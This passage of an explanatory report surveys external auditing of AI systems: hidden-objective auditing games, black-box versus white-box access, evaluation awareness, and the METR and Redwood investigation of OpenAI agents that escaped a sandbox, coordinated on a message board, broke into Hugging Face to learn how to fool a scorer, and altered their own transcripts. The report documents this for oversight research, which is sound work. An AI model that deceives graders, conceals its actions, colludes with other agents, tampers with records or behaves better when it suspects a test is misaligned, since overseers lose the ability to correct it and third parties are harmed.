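Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, instead gave Marks and colleagues' model to an AI investigator. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to examine its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators at once and pooled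 their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the idea to many more models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They installed each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, which gave 56 models.

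The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. A real auditor who reported ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would not be much help.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best additions were all black-box tools. Prefilling, in which the investigator wrote the opening words of the model's reply and the model continued it, raised the rate to 51.6%. User persona sampling raised it to 53.2%. Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text outside any conversation, raised it to 58.0%. These tools beat chat only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, partly because the investigator seldom used them well on its own.

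White-box tools did worse. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool altered the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, the investigator pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

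Some white-box tools did reveal the right clue. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can name, picked up concepts such as regulation and criticism of government in a model trained to oppose AI laws. With them, the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using text completion with varied prompts. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoders showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

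A better investigator might make better use of such clues, so these results reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as much as the tools' usefulness. The results on the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger concealment training, are also discouraging. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

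### Planted faults and natural ones

The way researchers install a fault affects how easily auditors find it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves clear traces in its internal activity. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces. If so, the games make white-box tools look more effective than they are.

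Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a reason to expect the opposite. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example in deciding whether to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models, which scored about 86% as well as the original model on conversation, and some could no longer give a reason for their decisions. Wang and colleagues installed the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then tried the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished next-word predictions from its middle layers. The tool's results tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

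In a second set of 19 models, those with better general knowledge were also much easier to read with the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76). If the same is true of larger models, a game played on damaged models could understate what white-box access offers. All the models in both sets had only one or two billion weights, so it is uncertain which is larger for frontier models, this error or the one Minder and colleagues identified.

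### Varying access, data and computing power

In the games, auditors with more access often had other advantages too. In experiments published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues separated the resources, varying three of them together: how much of the model's internal activity auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how much computing power they could use.

They represented the auditor by a probe, in this case a small neural network. For each combination of resources, they trained the probe on examples with known answers, using only the information an auditor would have, and tested it on new examples. They measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, so that one lucky run would not mislead them. The probe had one of three tasks:

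- **Estimating unfairness.** A classifier answers yes or no about people in two groups. The fairness gap is |average answer for group 1 − average answer for group 2|, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data and let the probe see between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.
- **Detecting manipulated answers.** A dishonest developer receives a query about one person but returns the model's answer about another. The researchers chose a similar person about whom the model was roughly as confident but gave the opposite answer. They used 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries to each.
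- **Detecting lies.** Four open language models, with between 24 and 72 billion weights, had been asked whether simple statements were true. Their instructions told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and learned from between 100 and 3,000 such transcripts.

For the first task, the measure was the average error in the estimated gap. For the other two, it was the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. On that scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

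| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with very small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |

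The differences between the tasks make sense because an auditor can measure this kind of unfairness from a classifier's answers alone, given enough of them, whereas a manipulated answer looks just like an honest one. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. It improved when given the model's confidence, and again when given the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation. The layer closest to the input was especially useful, probably because it retained details of the input that later layers had discarded.

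The dishonest developer in this experiment passed on real internal activity, but for the wrong person. A developer could also invent internal activity to match the right person. Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it.

For lies, nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, the one closest to the output. An auditor might therefore ask for that layer alone, and the company would reveal much less than if it opened the whole model.

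### A level curve

A level curve joins combinations of resources that give equally good audits, much as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. On Google's Gemma model, a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.930. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and only the probabilities of the words in the reply scored 0.932. The two lie on almost the same curve, so an auditor whom the company refused to let inside could have asked for 30 times as many transcripts instead. The exchange worked differently on the other models:

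| Model | 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |

The extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer on Mistral, but on Qwen they did not come close to replacing it. An auditor negotiating access to a closed model would not know which of the two it resembled, and finding out would require full access. The transcripts also need labels marking which replies are lies. Goyal and colleagues took their labelled transcripts from an existing collection, but an auditor of a new model might have none.

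The probes also generalized poorly to new kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the new tests, models gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On Llama and Mistral, the probes did no better than guessing in this test, slightly worse than they did with word probabilities alone. Training on more transcripts often worsened the results on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes fit the original kind too closely.

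Goyal and colleagues present their experiments as a template for studying other audits. Only the lie detection task involved language models, and the classifiers in the other two tasks took just five numbers as input. The idea that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another is more likely to carry over to frontier models than any of the specific rates of substitution.

### Is black-box access insufficient?

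In 2024, before any of these experiments, Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box audits. AI companies had been lobbying in favor of relying on them. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

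Their main objection, that auditors can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, matters most for unusual failures, including deliberately hidden ones. The API team's failure in the hidden-objective audit and the blue team's trouble with transcripts both support this. Sheshadri and colleagues' results are evidence against it, because a program that generated varied prompts found more planted behaviours than any white-box tool. However, the three best tools all required control over the format of the model's input, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, so a company could call an audit black-box and still withhold the most useful black-box methods.

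Casper and colleagues also argue that good answers can come from bad reasoning. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination and still rely on prejudice. A language model's explanation of an answer often doesn't match how the model reached it. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that whether outputs are enough depends on the auditor's question. Outputs were enough to measure a gap between two groups, but not to reveal that a developer had manipulated an answer.

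Taylor and colleagues' second phase strongly supports Casper and colleagues' case for using fine-tuning to find dormant abilities. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored what 160 person-hours of other work had failed to reveal. This is the clearest success for deeper access in any of these studies, and it didn't require anyone to interpret the model's internal activity. A company could offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights.

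The evidence for reading a model's internal activity is weaker. Doing so helped greatly with familiar kinds of lies, but Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box probes for deception only slightly outperformed black-box ones. Tlaie and Farrell likened black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, and argued that inspecting a model's internals could reveal harmful abilities whatever setting the model was used in. But probe scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar lies, which suggests that auditors can't yet do this reliably.

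Casper and colleagues concluded that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had. Both conclusions still hold after these tests. An auditor with white-box access can still do everything a black-box auditor can, and the false leads in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment came from using a poor tool, not from having white-box access. But companies that open their models to auditors, and people who read the auditors' reports, should not expect an audit to find every hidden fault.

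### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a thorough black-box audit will describe it too favourably. Asking more questions won't necessarily help, because the model may recognise those as a test too.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that this has become the main reason to give auditors white-box access. Apollo, which tests models for deception on behalf of AI companies, wrote the paper in May with the auditing institute AVERI. Apollo would benefit directly from the access it recommends.

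Several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had written in their reasoning text that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate at which o3 secretly broke its instructions or concealed its actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, adding such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that awareness of a test changed o3's behaviour, because the researchers altered the suspicion itself instead of only observing that it accompanied good conduct. In the first comparison, an auditor who saw only the original replies would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

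The experiment required editing the model's reasoning text, which ordinary API users can't do, but it didn't require access to weights or internal activity. Apollo argues for deeper access because a model can detect a test without writing anything about it. When Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos Preview model, the reasoning text mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases, while internal activity showed signs of awareness in 6.5%. A newer method, which translates internal activity into ordinary language, found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had written nothing about a test.

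Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Suppressing these patterns is the most useful form of white-box access for this purpose because it shows how the model might act if it believed the situation was real, whereas detecting awareness only gives an auditor reason to distrust the result.

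All of this white-box evidence came from the developer's own staff. It shows that such work is possible, but not that an outside auditor could do it as well in a few weeks. The detection rates also depend on probes. A probe trained to recognise obvious tests may fail on subtle ones, just as Goyal and colleagues' probes failed on new kinds of lie. Apollo says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. That is a sensible precaution for tests of deception, but the figures Apollo cites don't show that the assumption holds for every test.

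Auditors could also make their tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real uses of a model. This raised their score for how well a test conversation passes for a real one from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the model cheated on its tasks did not change significantly. Perhaps the artificial tests had not distorted that rate much, or the improved ones were still too easy to recognise. The method doesn't require the weights, but it needs material from real use, which an outside auditor would usually have to get from the developer.

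Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the model's raw reasoning text, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to its internal activity. It also proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or that something else would work as well. This rule would have given outsiders a version of Mythos Preview with its awareness suppressed. The fixed minimum matters too, because the rule alone would require little of a company that never examined its model's internal activity.

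## The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine a real failure. In an auditing game, the researchers who planted the fault can tell the auditors whether they found it, but here nobody could tell the investigators whether they were right. The investigators published the terms of their access along with their findings, so readers can see how those terms affected what they learned.

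### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using tools, and kept each one in an isolated environment called a sandbox. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and through that service they reached the internet. They used credentials that other people had left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging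 Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits, making six days in all.

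OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The first was the day an agent gained administrator access to the package service, and the last was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack? Did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and were some of them never intended for release?
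2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change during the incident?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, but the agreement left out others from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

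METR and Redwood took no payment. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw reasoning text. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

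The METR and Redwood investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI turned off its cybersecurity filters for them because the filters had interfered with their work. They could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for the other 95%. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

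In Casper and colleagues' terms, the investigators had extensive outside-the-box access but lacked even black-box access to the model that mattered most. Unlike Accolade's engineers, they could not change one thing, such as the agents' instructions, and rerun the test to see whether the agents still attacked Hugging Face. They therefore had to infer causes from the records.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers something was missing. According to a statement at the top of the published report, no other redactions were important to its conclusions. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and the size of individual agents' budgets. It also limited the report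 to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had contained over a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

These terms left the investigators less free to publish than Samba's developers had been under their agreement with Microsoft, but freer than the American Technical Committee had been.

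### What four extra days changed

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more. They received the complete contents of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records. OpenAI chose to proceed without those records at that point, saying they would take substantial extra time to put together.

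After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts it had supplied covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents doing other things. For the third visit, it searched instead for every agent that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought their total to about 1,300.

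The investigators then checked how complete the new set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the likely author for 99 messages and the exact posting action for 93. They concluded from this that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. Auditors who receive records chosen by a company could use the same check if they have a second source to sample from.

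The larger set also helped the investigators correct a basic misunderstanding. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that organised much of the work. A report written after the planned two days would have given a much poorer account of who did what. Even six days is far less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum for testing a model before release.

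### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and together they sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for several hours took part.

The agents had little need for Hugging Face to get the right answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Most of their later work went into finding ways to deceive this scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so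 an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated.

The agents also organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Their reasoning text showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

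Querying a model through an API would not have revealed most of this. Hugging Face could study what the intruders had done on its servers, but the evidence of why they were there was in OpenAI's transcripts. The investigation is therefore a strong practical argument for outside-the-box access, particularly to raw reasoning text.

### Missing data and unreliable readers

Wijk and colleagues disclosed gaps in their evidence. Some agents had communicated through other channels, and many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In tests the typical error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates may be off by hours. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The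 investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed many messages, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also could not read most of the material themselves, because a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and they spot-checked the well over a thousand pages of analysis it produced. One of their AI agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

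Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with that model. Still, three people could not have covered so much material in six days without AI tools, and auditors of future incidents will probably also have to choose between relying on such tools and covering less material.

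The agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators found small, obvious alterations but acknowledged that they could have missed more skilful ones. Even an auditor with complete, unredacted records may therefore be unable to establish what happened. Samba's developers did not have this problem, because the Windows servers they studied could not tamper with the developers' recordings of network traffic. The best protection is a second record that the agents could not reach. Here the investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board, and Hugging Face had its own evidence. These sources agree well enough to make the main course of events fairly certain, though not every detail.

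### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Forlini (2026) compared the two documents in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | May to late July |
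| Main subjects | The agents' reasoning and collaboration | The whole sequence of events, security failures, causes in training, planned remedies |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to their tasks |
| Altered records | Present in transcripts that OpenAI supplied | No observed attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see |

OpenAI's report is the better source on what went wrong before the attack. Agents in training began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' heavy use crashed the package service on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The report also covers the agents' intrusion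 into OpenAI's own systems. The agents could read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI also offered an explanation that the investigators had no permission to look for. During training, models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and this behaviour became more common over one training run. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym. Both findings are plausible but rest on OpenAI's own analysis.

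The disagreement about motive is partly a matter of emphasis. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists the search for solutions among the agents' lesser reasons, and OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to hide their cheating from automated graders. But the investigators' account is more worrying because it describes an attack on another company as part of an effort to avoid detection by a scorer. It also rests on detailed evidence from the agents' reasoning. The difference over altered records is harder to resolve. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs from those it gave the investigators, but neither document explains it.

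Both reports say little about the people involved. OpenAI discloses that staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not how they decided this, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's non-profit oversight, points out that the public does not know whether the board's safety committee knew of the earlier failures. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators had asked about prompts, but they answered that question with a summary.

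### Was it independent?

Critics object most to the scope. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators would cover, and those dates excluded the warnings in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The agreed questions were almost all about the conduct of OpenAI's agents rather than the company's. The investigators could explain how the attack developed, but they could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

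OpenAI also had influence over the text, because it had the right to redact and because METR depends on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. Some readers decided that the investigation should not be called independent.

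Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes an article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who object that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel companies to hand over evidence, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI, but Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

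The investigators say their work set an "excellent precedent". They point to the unredacted transcripts, the staff who made time for them during a busy period, and OpenAI's willingness to bring them in while its own investigation was still under way. Platformer also credits OpenAI, saying the company did not have to disclose so much and gave the researchers access voluntarily. OpenAI could also have ended the arrangement after the planned two days, when the investigators had a weaker report and fewer embarrassing findings.

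OpenAI does not appear to have dictated the published findings, since they conflict with its own account on two important points. Neil Barrett, the trustee in the Microsoft case, showed similar independence from the company that had shortlisted him. But Barrett's job was to judge whether Microsoft had met its obligations, whereas Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether OpenAI had met its obligations. They also had to negotiate with OpenAI over what they published.

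The investigation is a good precedent for access to records and for telling readers the terms of that access, but a poor one for deciding what outsiders may ask. It also falls short of what METR had wanted. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations, ideally by independent researchers, into how the motives behind serious misbehaviour arise from training and deployment. The agreement with OpenAI ruled out investigating the role of training.

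## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an auditor's employee who works inside an AI company with some of the access its own staff have. Such an evaluator might notice a problem while there is still time to fix it, whereas the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack arrived after the damage was done and left once they had answered an agreed list of questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. METR had tried a looser arrangement with four companies earlier that year.

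### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. METR assessed how each company used and monitored its agents, whereas outside testers had often seen only a finished model shortly before its release. It planned to repeat the assessment periodically. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the four weeks from 16 February.

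Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning text. Each company also gave METR unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI, and how fast its work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the unpublished facts that METR could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four.

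METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. It considered their means (what harmful actions they could take), their motive (whether they might attempt them) and their opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected them to get substantially better at this within months. In July, OpenAI's agents secretly organised the attack on Hugging Face, although they had started out in a test authorised by OpenAI.

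The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR gave them notice by sending a draft a week before publication, and it made only minor edits in response. Under earlier agreements, METR had needed company approval for some of its reports.

Other terms were weaker. A company could leave the pilot unannounced at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn. Companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished facts about themselves, and METR noted these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

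METR also acknowledged that it depended on the companies' goodwill. It accepted most redactions without argument, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a government or a customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. One reader commented beneath the newsletter edition that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The pilot still produced useful findings, but a company with something serious to hide could have left the pilot.

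### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei thought companies could not credibly promise to slow down unless outsiders could verify it, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

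OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord on working with outside auditors, which set a lower standard than employee-like access.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time the model could sabotage its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alert, which an evaluator cannot learn from a model's answers. According to OpenAI's own account of the incident, its staff had investigated an alert in June and let the test continue, which supports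 the point about procedures.

The comparison with bank supervisors drew criticism almost immediately. A supervisor works for the state, and a bank cannot dismiss one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it was not, because METR was too small and not properly independent, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an accountant conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

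METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is some evidence against the charge that METR cannot be independent. These criticisms can embarrass Anthropic, but Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who can call on a regulator with legal powers.

Within two weeks of Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. Security researchers commonly give companies such a delay, as Carlini and colleagues did after they found a way to steal part of a model. The delay makes most sense for flaws that attackers could exploit. There is less reason to delay the news that a company's staff ignored a warning,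 for example, because nobody can use that information to attack the company.

### Anthropic admits METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, they can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive material.

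Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes showing outside evaluators safety information that the company won't publish. Some of this information could help people with malicious aims, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The evaluators would publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does. They must not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. They also need enough expertise to recognise how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

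Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability matters because an embedded evaluator may be the only outsider to see a particular model or set of records, in which case no other auditor can check the work for mistakes.

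### When the evidence stays secret

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much unpublished material can matter. Anthropic argues in these reports that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and METR has commented on parts of the argument after seeing material that the public can't.

In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence because of the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially at an earlier stage. Much of this criticism concerns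 the logic of the argument, so a careful outsider could have made it with only the survey questions and results.

Withheld material mattered more in two documents METR published on 5 November, based on what it called a high-access assessment. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

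The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder for outsiders to assess. It considers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

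Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals and would also help them do what METR was worried about. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Readers need to see such evidence more than usual, because another expert might reasonably reach a different conclusion from it. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing anything by showing the same material to a second evaluator.

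NPR reports that the assessment nonetheless increased worries about how soon companies could use AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. Lawmakers who act on these calls will have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

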